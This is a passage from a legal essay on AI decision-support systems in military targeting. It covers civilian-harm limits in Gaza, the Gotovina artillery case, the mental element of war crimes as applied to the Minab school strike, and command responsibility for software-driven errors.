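The Times also reported that the army removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. This may have mattered as much as the limit of 20 per strike, since fifty strikes a day within that limit could endanger 1,000 civilians. Now that the pace of human analysts no longer keeps the number of strikes down, a daily limit may be the only rule that restrains the total.

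Israel's army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods. According to The Forward, it also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. This is relevant to proportionality because an enemy who hides in homes leaves fewer ways to attack without harming families. But the attack must still be proportionate, since the families remain civilians. The Times described a strike that killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. In 2014 the army had warned before trying to kill him, and he escaped. This time it gave no warning. The army could argue that a warning would have let him escape again, though that argument would be much weaker for a junior fighter.

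The army has also said that it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm. Dorsey quotes an officer who told +972 that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If officers treated every estimate under 20 as acceptable, he was right, even if the army's written rules mentioned proportionality.

### What an estimate reveals and what it leaves out

The case for machine estimates is strong where the alternative is a guess. Software that combines drone video, phone data and building plans could detect that a family has moved back into a house the staff thinks is empty. It can also compare dozens of weapons and times of day and find a less harmful option that a tired planner would miss. The Israeli army credits its tools with reducing civilian harm, and Dorsey, a critic, accepts that such systems can sometimes help protect civilians.

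A recorded estimate also makes a commander easier to question. Without one, he can always say that he expected little harm. If he wrote down that he expected three deaths and 19 people died, someone can ask why and check whether his estimates are usually too low. Dorsey wants armies to measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike so that they can learn from the difference.

The reliability of an estimate depends heavily on its source. The phone counts in northern Gaza were a poor source, and Nukta reported that the army relied on a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. According to Fortune, some of +972's sources said that systems often misjudged how many people were in a building. A population table compiled in peacetime will be wrong once displaced families crowd into their relatives' homes. Dorsey says that many models leave out secondary explosions and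 the later effects of destroying things like water supplies.

She objects more broadly to what she calls quantification logics, the habit of turning legal and moral judgments into numbers. She traces it to the Vietnam war, when American officials scored the pacification of villages using subjective and sometimes manipulated data. She thinks a preset limit makes a certain number of deaths seem normal. She also warns of anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgments towards it. A commander who has read "12" may stay close to that number even when a new report suggests that more people are in the house.

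Taylor Woodcock's objection would apply even to an accurate estimate. According to the Asser Institute's (2023) summary, she concludes that current systems cannot make the contextual, qualitative and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. She distinguishes software that supplies information, such as the number of people in a building, from software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. She considers the second kind unfit for its purpose because it would compare the case with patterns in past data, while the law requires someone to judge the case itself. Information systems trouble her less, though they can still shape the decision through what they select or omit. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI has a similar effect on the vaguer parts of the rules on distinction and precautions.

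Woodcock is persuasive about recommendations. A system trained on strikes that an army approved would learn what the army tends to approve rather than what the law allows. Dorsey's case against limits is less complete. When the limit was zero, junior officers had to ask permission, which protected civilians, and abolishing limits would give those officers more freedom. In the accounts from Gaza, the damage came from a high limit for low-value targets, which officers could apply without considering the individual case.

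### When the target may be a civilian

Staffs usually estimate collateral damage after others have decided that the target is a fighter, so they count only bystanders as civilian deaths. This is a mistake if the target list contains many errors. Suppose 26 per cent of the people on the list are civilians, as on the unchecked list in the earlier example, and the staff expects four bystanders to die in each strike. The staff would expect 100 strikes to kill 100 fighters and 400 civilians, but the strikes would actually kill 74 fighters and 426 civilians, because 26 of the targets were civilians.

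| Bystanders expected to die per strike | Civilians killed per fighter, if every target is a fighter | Civilians killed per fighter, if 26% of targets are civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 27.4 |

The expected advantage falls by about a quarter in every row, assuming that killing a civilian by mistake brings no advantage. The first row shows that even a limit of zero does not prevent civilian deaths if it covers only bystanders. If one target in 20 is also away when the bomb falls, the figure in the third row rises from 5.8 to just over 6.

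Most of the problem remains even if the rule counts only incidental harm. A lawyer might argue that a man the army attacked on purpose is not a bystander, so a mistake about him falls under the duty to verify. That may be right, but the attacker still has to weigh the advantage he anticipates, and he cannot reasonably anticipate the full advantage from every strike if he knows that a quarter of the names are wrong. Even with the 26 mistaken targets left out of the count of bystanders, the strikes in the third row would kill 5.4 bystanders per fighter instead of four.

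Verification therefore affects proportionality too. With the stronger check in the earlier example, which left 7 per cent of the names wrong, the third row would show 4.4 civilians killed per fighter. The officer weighing a strike needs to know how likely the target is to be a fighter and how many people live with him.

### The 200-metre standard in Gotovina

Judges have also tried to use a fixed number to assess an attack after it happened. In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina, a region held by Serb forces, and shelled Knin and three other towns. The ICTY tried General Ante Gotovina, who commanded the operation in the south. To decide whether the shelling was indiscriminate, the judges had to work out what the gunners had aimed at. They knew that at least 900 projectiles had been fired at Knin in two days, but could locate only some of the impacts.

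The witnesses disagreed about how far from its target a shell might land. A Dutch artillery expert said that a comparable gun firing from 14.5 kilometres could miss by up to 55 metres from the gun and shell alone. Wind, temperature and other outside factors could each add 18 to 60 metres. Gotovina's artillery chief put the error at 70 to 75 metres. A UN officer who had been in Knin thought it acceptable for a first shot to land within 400 metres of its target.

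In 2011, the ICTY trial judges accepted that the gunners had aimed at a military target if a shell landed within 200 metres of one. At least 50 projectiles had landed 300 to 700 metres away, which the judges thought was too many to be accidental. They convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

The appeal judges held unanimously that the trial judges had derived the 200-metre standard wrongly, according to the ICTY's summary. The ICTY's 2012 appeal judgment explains that no evidence had suggested the figure, and that the trial judges had applied it to all four towns even though shells become less accurate with distance and the distance to the guns varied by as much as eight kilometres. By three votes to two, the appeal judges decided that the finding of unlawful shelling could not stand without the standard, and Gotovina was freed. One dissenter, Carmel Agius, asked how gunners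 who could hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres.

The 200-metre standard was about aim, but the case also included a finding on proportionality. The Croatians had fired 12 shells from about 25 kilometres away at the apartment building of the Serb leader Milan Martić, at an hour when civilians were likely to be on the streets. Their artillery chief admitted that the chance of hitting him was very slight. The trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive but gave no figures. The appeal judges, in extracts collected by Voudouri in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, criticised them for making no "concrete assessment of comparative military advantage" and no finding on casualties. The appeal judges gave the proportionality finding little weight but did not rule that the shelling was proportionate.

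The appeal judges wanted any number to rest on evidence about the weapon and the conditions. A commander who defended a strike on the ground that his estimate was below 20 would also be asked where the 20 came from. But a prosecutor would have a harder task, because she must prove that the harm was excessive and has no agreed figure to compare it with. A record of the harm and advantage the commander expected would give her some of what the Martić finding lacked.

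The trial judges also wrote in a footnote that if shells had strayed 700 metres by accident, a court would have to consider whether an army may use such guns against targets in a town at all. The appeal judges took no position on this. An officer who blames civilian deaths on his software's error rate raises the same question about whether he was allowed to use the software.

### Who is responsible for a preset limit

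The person who sets a limit and the person who applies it are responsible for different decisions. The general who sets the limit, like the officer who sets a system's threshold, makes one decision that covers hundreds of strikes. Under the case law in the ICTY's trial judgment, a person who plans or orders an attack can be guilty if he knew a crime was substantially likely to result and one did. A general who allowed 20 deaths for any junior fighter, knowing that most junior fighters mattered little to the war, might meet that test. Setting a limit is not in itself a crime, and he would have a good defence if he had ordered his officers to judge each case and made sure they did.

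The limit allows the officer who applies it to approve a strike but does not require him to. He must still refuse a strike that he expects to cause excessive harm, even if the estimate is below 20. If he could see that the target was a guard and that 12 people were in the house, he cannot shift the blame to the general. He is less to blame if his screen showed only that the strike was within the limit, though he should still have asked who the man was and who was with him. Whoever designed a screen that left out this information shares the blame.

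The general also has information that the officer may lack. Suppose the general sincerely believed that 20 civilian deaths for each fighter would be lawful, and he knew that 26 per cent of the names were wrong. To stay within his own ratio, he would have to limit bystander deaths to 14 for each target. The officers below him could not make that correction unless someone told them the error rate.

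## Whether acting on a list known to contain errors is a crime

Suppose a general knows from his army's own accuracy check that 26 per cent of the people on a target list are civilians, and he orders the strikes without checking further. He has almost certainly failed in his duty to verify targets, but whether he has committed a war crime depends on his state of mind and partly on which court tries him.

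### Why a careless attack is not automatically a war crime

War crimes are a subset of IHL breaches, and many breaches fall outside it. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of the Third Geneva Convention letting prisoners of war have musical instruments. A camp commandant who confiscates a guitar breaks the treaty, but no court would try him as a war criminal.

The duty to verify targets matters far more, but breaking it is not a separate crime either. Rona, a law professor, helped draft the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which sets out what a prosecutor must prove. He reports that the drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague to justify punishment. The ICTY's statute had no such crime, but its judges linked precautions to the rule of distinction in the Kupreškić case. Rona takes this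 to suggest that failing to take precautions probably also breaches that rule, though he concedes that this is far from making the failure a war crime in itself.

A prosecutor therefore has to charge a careless strike as some other crime, usually making civilians the object of attack. The hard part is then proving the mental element.

### What "wilfully" covers

Under Additional Protocol I, it is a grave breach, one of the most serious violations, to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack that kills or badly injures them. According to the tribunal's summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges in General Galić's trial followed the published commentary on the Protocol and held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. On that reading, the word covers an officer who read the accuracy check and went ahead without good reason, which is reckless,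 but not one who never thought about the error rate, which is only negligent.

The prosecution still has to show that the attacker was aware that his victims were civilians or, if their status was in doubt, that no reasonable person could have taken them for combatants. The general with the list knowingly took a large risk, which sounds like recklessness. But his lawyer could say that each man was nearly three times as likely to be a fighter as a civilian, so it was reasonable to believe he was a fighter. The prosecutor has the stronger argument if a check was easy, but if it would have taken days the army did not have, the defence might well win.

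The mental element the tribunal required varied. For the crime of spreading terror among civilians, the same judges ruled that recklessness was not enough and required proof that Galić specifically intended the terror. For attacks against civilians, an earlier trial chamber had required that the attacker knew civilians were the target, or that it was "impossible not to know". Another ruling, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international criminal law, left open whether anything less than direct intent is enough.

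Scholars disagree about how far the Galić reading extends. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, relies on it to argue that recklessness can be enough for war crimes generally. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, also cites the Red Cross study of customary law and the jurist Antonio Cassese, who wrote in 1999 that a court may convict someone who shells a town knowing there is a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, challenges the claim that the tribunals' case law establishes such a general rule. Cassese's example also differs from the use of a targeting list, because his gunner endangers everyone in the town, while an officer with a list aims at one man he believes to be a fighter.

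### Intent and mistake in the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court instead applies Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires both intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided". A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. A man's civilian status is a circumstance, and an officer who knows there is a 26 per cent chance that a man is a civilian is not aware that the man is one. For the crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor must also prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

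The court's judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 covers anything less than this. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga thought it could cover a person who foresaw a harmful result as possible and accepted it. This state of mind, called dolus eventualis, overlaps heavily with recklessness. In 2014, the appeal judges in the same case required virtual certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats this strict reading as a deeper obstacle to convictions than the technical complexity of military AI.

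Those who want recklessness to count can argue that the phrase "unless otherwise provided" leaves room for it, because Article 8, which lists the war crimes, draws on older law that accepts it. This is difficult to argue because Article 8 of the Rome Statute uses "intentionally" where the Protocol uses "wilfully". Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, accepts in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that these crimes currently require direct intent. She expects the standard to shift towards knowledge and risk as people increasingly supervise machines instead of choosing targets themselves. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so her prediction was untested.

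Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it negates the mental element of the crime. Suppose an officer honestly but carelessly believes that a schoolteacher is a fighter. If the crime requires knowledge, his belief excuses him, because Article 32 does not require a mistake to be reasonable. If recklessness is enough, he is excused only if he was unaware of the risk that he was wrong or had good reason to take it. The general is in a worse position because he knew the list contained errors. He was mistaken only about particular men, whose names he may not have read.

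| What the accused knew when he approved the strike | Galić reading | Strict reading of Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The man was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty |
| One name in four was wrong, and nobody had checked this one | Arguable | Probably not guilty |
| The file would probably clear the man, so he chose not to open it | Probably guilty | Unsettled |
| His superiors said the list was 99 per cent accurate, and he did not ask how they knew | Not guilty | Not guilty |

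The third case is unsettled because many national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and a prosecutor could ask the International Criminal Court to do the same. Without such a rule, an officer could avoid liability by choosing not to read the file.

### The argument from a hundred strikes

A prosecutor might try to satisfy Article 30 by considering all the strikes together. The chance that any one target is a civilian is 26 per cent, which is far below virtual certainty. But if the general orders strikes on 100 names drawn at random from a long list, the chance that all of them are fighters is about one in 12 trillion. He can be sure that his forces will kill civilians whom they have mistaken for fighters. Article 30 treats a person as intending a consequence if he is aware that it will occur, so the prosecutor could argue that the general intended those deaths.

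The trouble is that the same reasoning applies to much better lists.

| Share of names that are wrong | Civilians expected among 100 targets | Chance that none of the 100 is a civilian | Strikes needed for a 99% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26 | About 1 in 12 trillion | 16 |
| 7% | 7 | 0.07% | 64 |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 4,603 |

The stronger check in the earlier example left an error rate of 7 per cent. A general who used it would still be practically certain to hit a civilian within 100 strikes. Even with one wrong name in 1,000, a force that struck 5,000 targets, as US forces reportedly did in the first 96 hours in Iran, would have a 99 per cent chance of attacking at least one target by mistake.

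An army that gave up software would face the same argument, because no army has a method that never fails. According to the Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Those figures measure object recognition, not the accuracy of an approved target list. If near-certainty of some mistakes were enough for guilt, any large campaign would be criminal, and a general would gain nothing in law by reducing his errors.

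The argument also changes what the crime is. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, stresses that the law almost always defines war crimes in attack by conduct, not by result. The prosecutor must prove whom the accused directed an attack at. A general who knows that some targets will turn out to be civilians has still directed each strike at a supposed fighter. Similarly, a commander who is certain that some bystanders will die commits no crime if the expected harm is not excessive.

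A supporter of the argument could reply that the commander at least weighs the lives of bystanders against the military advantage, whereas nobody weighs the lives of men wrongly marked as fighters. This is a fair point, but it supports a different charge, that of launching a disproportionate attack. The Galić judges held that a person commits this crime if he acts wilfully, knowing of circumstances that lead to an expectation of excessive civilian casualties. The error rate is such a circumstance. Rona thinks that proportionality is irrelevant when an attack rests on a mistake, because the attacker sees no civilian harm to weigh. That is right for an attacker who suspects nothing, but not for one who expects 26 of every hundred targets to be mistakes. The prosecutor would still have to overcome the objection that intended targets are not bystanders.

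The number of strikes matters more as evidence of recklessness. On the imaginary list, a general who refuses the stronger check accepts 19 more civilian targets per 100 strikes than one who orders it. Both are certain to make mistakes, but only the one who refuses may be taking an unjustified risk. To judge that, a court would need to know how long the check would have taken and what harm the delay would have done.

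Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no agreement among states. She is replying to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that mistakes by autonomous weapons create no larger accountability gap than accidents by human soldiers. In one of his examples, a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller clears the soldier who fired it, provided the soldier did not suspect it might malfunction. A commander who knows from the accuracy check that the list contains errors cannot meet that condition.

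### The dispute over Minab

Lawyers have argued over these standards since a US missile hit the school in Minab, which an outdated database entry still listed as part of a neighbouring naval base. Joseph N. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security, March 2026) concludes that the attack breached the rule of distinction because the building was a school, and that the failure to check old data against current information separately breached the duty to take precautions. But he writes that the error "falls well short" of intentionally attacking a civilian object, because no one in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, similarly writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that the strike was a war crime only if the attackers intentionally directed it at civilians or civilian objects with the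 required knowledge.

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it.

The charge covers only uniformed service members, while the wrong label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which also employs civilians. Prosecutors would also have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult if a whole office had let its records become outdated. This would be easier with the general who had the 26 per cent list, because a document shows what he knew. Even a conviction would describe the offence as a failure at work and would not mention the people killed. Kumar quotes two military law scholars who object that American military law has no specific war crimes,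 so the same murder charge covers killing a spouse in Los Angeles and killing a prisoner in Iraq. Cox, who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, agrees that murder and manslaughter charges are a poor fit for targeting errors.

Bo disagrees with Orenstein about how much the carelessness can prove. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she accepts that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

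Her general point is sound, because courts have to infer what people were thinking from what they did. The Galić judges accepted that some apparently disproportionate attacks may show that civilians were the real target. But her claim about Minab goes further than the evidence available at the time allowed. An officer who did not care whether the building was a school might well skip the check, but so might an officer who assumed that the database was current, and that officer would only be negligent.

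A warning would help to distinguish recklessness from a genuine accident. Woodcock and Dorsey write that using data known to be outdated, as analysts reportedly knew the Minab records to be, is arguably reckless disregard for civilian harm. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon why it had ignored an analyst's concerns and why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If the warning reached somebody with the power to remove the school, Orenstein's premise fails for that person. If it got no further than a junior official, those who ordered the strike may still not have known. Boothby wants investigators to establish whether any doubts reached the people who made the decision.

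The Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on an Iranian school may already contain the answer. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the pressure to publish it. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation of the still unreleased review. According to Bloomberg, outdated imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. This supersedes the accounts from March, when officials thought a role for AI unlikely. Overreliance points to negligence, but it would help to prove recklessness if somebody had told the staff how unreliable the system or its data was.

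More than 100 American-based experts in international law, including Schmitt, said in April that the strike probably violated IHL and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The dispute with Orenstein is therefore largely about which standard applies. He relies on Article 30, but the International Criminal Court could not try the case because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. In American military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately, so recklessness would not be enough under it either. Kumar points out that the American standard would not protect anyone from prosecution under international law.

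Rona also concludes that failing to take adequate precautions is a war crime under American law, though not under the Rome Statute. The War Crimes Act incorporates part of a 1907 Hague treaty that requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. A successful prosecution would depend on a court treating a primary school as one of these buildings, which is plausible, and convicting for poor precautions alone, which is far less certain. Rona expects no prosecution under the present administration. A later one could still bring charges, because the Act allows the death penalty when a war crime causes death, and no time limit applies to such crimes.

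### Shifting the burden to the commander

*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption that would make recklessness easier to prove. A court would presume that a commander was reckless if he authorised a high-risk decision support system or failed to prevent its use, and he would be liable unless he could show due diligence in deploying it. Cho argues that opaque software hides who did what and with what state of mind, so the people in charge should have to produce the evidence.

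Cho's proposed rule would correct a bad incentive by making it legally risky not to measure a list's error rate. At present, a general who orders an accuracy check creates the best evidence against himself, while one who never measures the error rate can say that he did not know it. Under the rule, a careful commander would also have evidence of his care, such as tests in the territory where his forces used the software and a record of independent checks on each name.

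The International Criminal Court could not adopt such a rule without amending its statute. Article 66 presumes the accused innocent and puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor. Article 67 gives the accused a right not to face "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal", which describes Cho's presumption almost exactly. Even with that amendment, if the strict reading of Article 30 is right, a commander who failed to rebut the presumption would still go free, because recklessness is not enough to convict him.

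National legislators have more freedom. They could require the commander only to point to some evidence that he took care, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Many legal systems treat self-defence this way. Under Cho's version, the accused must prove his diligence. Even a careful commander could be convicted because his government had classified the test results or the contractor that ran the tests refused to hand them over.

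The Lieber Institute's *Guilty Unless Proven Innocent* criticizes the International Criminal Court for often relying on general patterns of presumption, and paying too little attention to the circumstances of particular acts, when it convicted Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur. That case was not about targeting software, but judges would probably be even more tempted to substitute presumption for evidence about the accused in cases involving software that few of them understand.

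Armies could get much of the benefit from an order that forbids officers to use a targeting system unless someone has measured its error rate in the current theatre within, say, the past month, and that requires a record of every check on a name. An officer who ignored the order would be guilty of dereliction. The prosecutor would have to prove that the test or the record was missing, which is far easier than proving what the officer was thinking, and the officer would keep the presumption of innocence. The penalty would be much lighter than for a war crime, and the army would still have to be willing to prosecute its own officers.

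## Command responsibility when the error comes from software

Command responsibility can make superiors liable for crimes they did not order, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. When a mistaken strike began with a software error, there may have been no such crime, so a prosecutor who cannot convict the officer who approved the strike may not be able to use command responsibility against that officer's superiors either.

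Article 86 of Additional Protocol I sets the basic rule that superiors can be held responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that he was committing it or was going to, and did not do everything feasible within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 adds that a commander who is aware of a breach must start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a similar rule to crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try.

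The prosecutor has to prove a subordinate's crime, the superior's effective control over the subordinate, some degree of knowledge, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures. The leading judgments are mostly about the last three, because the cases involved murder, rape, torture and plunder, which nobody could mistake for honest errors.

### Control and notice

Zdravko Mucić ran the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia in 1992 without a letter of appointment. The ICTY appeal judges held in 2001 that he could be responsible as a superior without one, because he controlled the guards, arranged transfers and classified detainees for release or further detention. Their test was whether he had the material ability to prevent crimes or punish the people who committed them. Under that test, the superior in a targeting cell would be whoever can change the analysts' procedure or take one of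 them off duty, even if the organisation chart puts someone else in charge.

The prosecution also wanted the judges to hold superiors liable if they lacked information because they had seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The judges refused, holding that a superior "had reason to know" only if information available to him put him on notice. A commander who never sets up a monitoring system may face military discipline, but that failure alone does not make him guilty of his subordinates' crimes. However, the judges allowed a court to presume knowledge if a commander had the means to find out and deliberately did not.

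The information that puts a commander on notice can be general. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read the report, as long as it was available to him. A colonel whose headquarters logs every approval might therefore be on notice of what the log contains even if he has never opened it, which would leave him more exposed to liability than a colonel who never asked for a log.

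In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the trial judges took a broader view of when a commander "had reason to know" of crimes. The appeal judges corrected them in 2004, holding that Čelebići had settled the matter, according to *Had reason to know standard*, a page in the case-law database of IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work. The appeal judges of the tribunal for Rwanda had already advised trial judges not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence.

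The test in the Rome Statute is instead whether a military commander knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call this a deliberately broader standard. The difference may be small in practice. The Čelebići judges thought that "had reason to know", if it includes a duty to inquire further on the basis of general information, did not differ materially from the "should have known" standard used in some trials after the Second World War. The difference matters most for a commander who has no information because nobody under him collects any. The tribunal's standard would protect him, but an ICC prosecutor could argue that he should have asked.

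Command responsibility also depends on how serious a warning the commander had. General Pavle Strugar's forces had unlawfully shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik before they attacked a nearby hill, Srđ. The trial judges accepted that he knew there was a real risk that they would shell the Old Town again, but required a strong risk. The appeal judges ruled in 2008 that this was an error of law, because information alarming enough to justify further inquiry was sufficient.

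That ruling weakens an argument by Malik and colleagues about autonomous cyber weapons. They read the Blaškić judgment to mean that a commander's knowledge of what a system could do is not enough to establish command responsibility. Their reading is persuasive for a system with no record of failure. But a commander who has a report that his staff keep attacking civilians because of bad recommendations knows much more than what the system could do.

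### How far the duty extends

Amir Kubura took command of a Bosnian Army brigade on 1 April 1993. Prosecutors charged him with failing to punish killings that its troops had allegedly committed in January. In the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), which also covered his superior Enver Hadžihasanović, the appeal judges held, three to two, that a commander is not liable for crimes committed before he took command. Shahabuddeen, in *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, admitted that no known case supported such liability but did not think this settled the question.

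The trial went ahead on other charges. IWPR, a journalism organisation that covered the tribunal, reports in *Command Responsibility Convictions* that Hadžihasanović and Kubura were the first people the tribunal convicted solely for their subordinates' crimes. The trial judges sentenced Hadžihasanović to five years and Kubura to two and a half.

In a long air campaign, the rule on earlier crimes could leave no commander liable for failing to punish a crime. Suppose that investigators take six months to identify the dead and find that analysts knowingly approved civilians as targets. The colonel who commanded the analysts at the time may have left without learning of it, and his successor is not criminally liable for failing to punish them. The successor still cannot ignore the findings, because the appeal judges in the same case held in 2008 that unpunished past crimes can, depending on the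 circumstances, put a superior on notice of the risk of new ones.

Once a commander is on notice, he must act. The leading judgment on how much he must do is the one that acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese armed group whose troops fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The crimes properly within the charges were one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage. Bemba had set up inquiries and a court martial, which the trial judges found inadequate. The ICC (2018) overturned his conviction by three votes to two.

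The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. He may weigh costs and benefits, and choose the measure that least disrupts his operations if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges must identify a specific measure that was available to him and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, and must not use hindsight to list things he might have done.

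Suppose a colonel learns that his analysts are approving people they know to be civilians because the software gave them high scores. He could suspend the software, bring back the rule on second sources or replace the analysts. Under the Bemba judgment he does not have to choose the most drastic option. Raising the score needed to mark someone as a target would probably not be enough, because the analysts were ignoring what they already knew, and an email asking them to take more care would do even less.

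The majority also held that a court can fault a commander for a defective inquiry only if the defects were serious, he knew about them, and he had the practical means and the authority to correct them. This matters for software because few colonels can tell a good test of a neural network from a poor one. A colonel who orders an audit and receives a worthless one may have done enough, unless someone told him it was worthless.

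Prosecutors must also tell the accused beforehand which measures he should have taken. Bemba's trial judges said he could have moved his troops away from civilians, but the charges had not mentioned this, so he had no chance to show that it was impractical. In a targeting case, a prosecutor would have to allege, for example, that the colonel should have restored the second source by a certain date, which she could hardly do without knowing how his cell worked.

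She would also need to know roughly how many crimes there were. The majority pointed out that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might be adequate against 20. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018), so a different bench might ask more of commanders.

### When the analyst has committed no crime

If an analyst's superiors tell him that a target list is 99 per cent accurate, and he approves a strike on a schoolteacher in good faith, he lacks the mental element of a war crime. His colonel is then not liable under command responsibility, which requires a subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. This holds even if the colonel had read a report putting the error rate at 26 per cent.

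A commander who knows about errors also does not necessarily know about crimes. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison, the ICTY appeal judges held that information about beatings was not enough to make a superior liable for torture. The superior also needed some information that the guards had one of the purposes that turn a beating into torture. By the same reasoning, a report that a target list contains civilians puts a colonel on notice of mistakes, but he would be on notice of a war crime only if he also had some sign that his analysts knew they were approving civilians or, if recklessness is enough, that they were ignoring the risk.

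Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I cover breaches as well as crimes. An analyst who fails to do everything feasible to verify a target commits a breach, even if he commits no crime. A colonel who knows of the breach must discipline the analyst where that is warranted, and may face discipline himself if he does not. Criminal courts cannot punish the colonel for that failure, because the statutes of the ICTY and the ICC make superiors liable only for their subordinates' crimes.

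The colonel may still be guilty in his own right. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. A colonel who puts a man he knows to be a civilian on the list, so that an unsuspecting analyst will approve him, commits the crime through the analyst. This rule makes a malicious superior liable but does little about a careless one, because the prosecutor has to prove the colonel's own intent and knowledge.

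There may also be a guilty person between the analyst and the general. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold added 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list. A major who knows those figures and orders strikes on the added names cannot plausibly believe that any given one is a fighter, since about 93 per cent are civilians. If a court convicted the major, a general who knew what the major was doing and let him continue could be liable as his superior. The analysts' innocence would not be a defence for either officer.

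### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat decision support systems as "digital subordinates", so that command responsibility would no longer require a guilty human subordinate. Commanders have to train their troops, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with IHL and correcting its errors. Stepping in would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Since nobody can discipline a program, punishment would fall on the people behind it.

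Scharf and Bazzy would also widen the class of commanders. They argue that if a programmer's choice of data and thresholds decides who appears on the target list, the programmer exercises a form of command, and so do the procurement officer and the operator. Each could be liable for what they should have known. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would convict people without fault, and believe that judges could adopt their approach without a new treaty. They fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would give states a chance to weaken them.

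Blaming only an analyst who had 20 seconds to check a target would let the people who designed his job escape responsibility. Comparing the software to troops is also a sensible guide to what a careful commander does. The published commentary on Additional Protocol I lists the training of subordinates among the things that can put a superior on notice. A report that engineers trained a system on files about rescue workers is a similar warning.

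As a rule of criminal law, however, the proposal still lacks an underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that the software has no intent, and without the required intent there is no war crime. A court could not solve this by asking whether the software's error would have been a crime if a human had made it, because a human analyst who recommended the schoolteacher by honest mistake would not have committed a crime either. The court would have to pretend that the software had a guilty mind. If it did so for every wrongful death, commanders would be guilty whenever they should have foreseen an error, which amounts to a new offence of negligent supervision.

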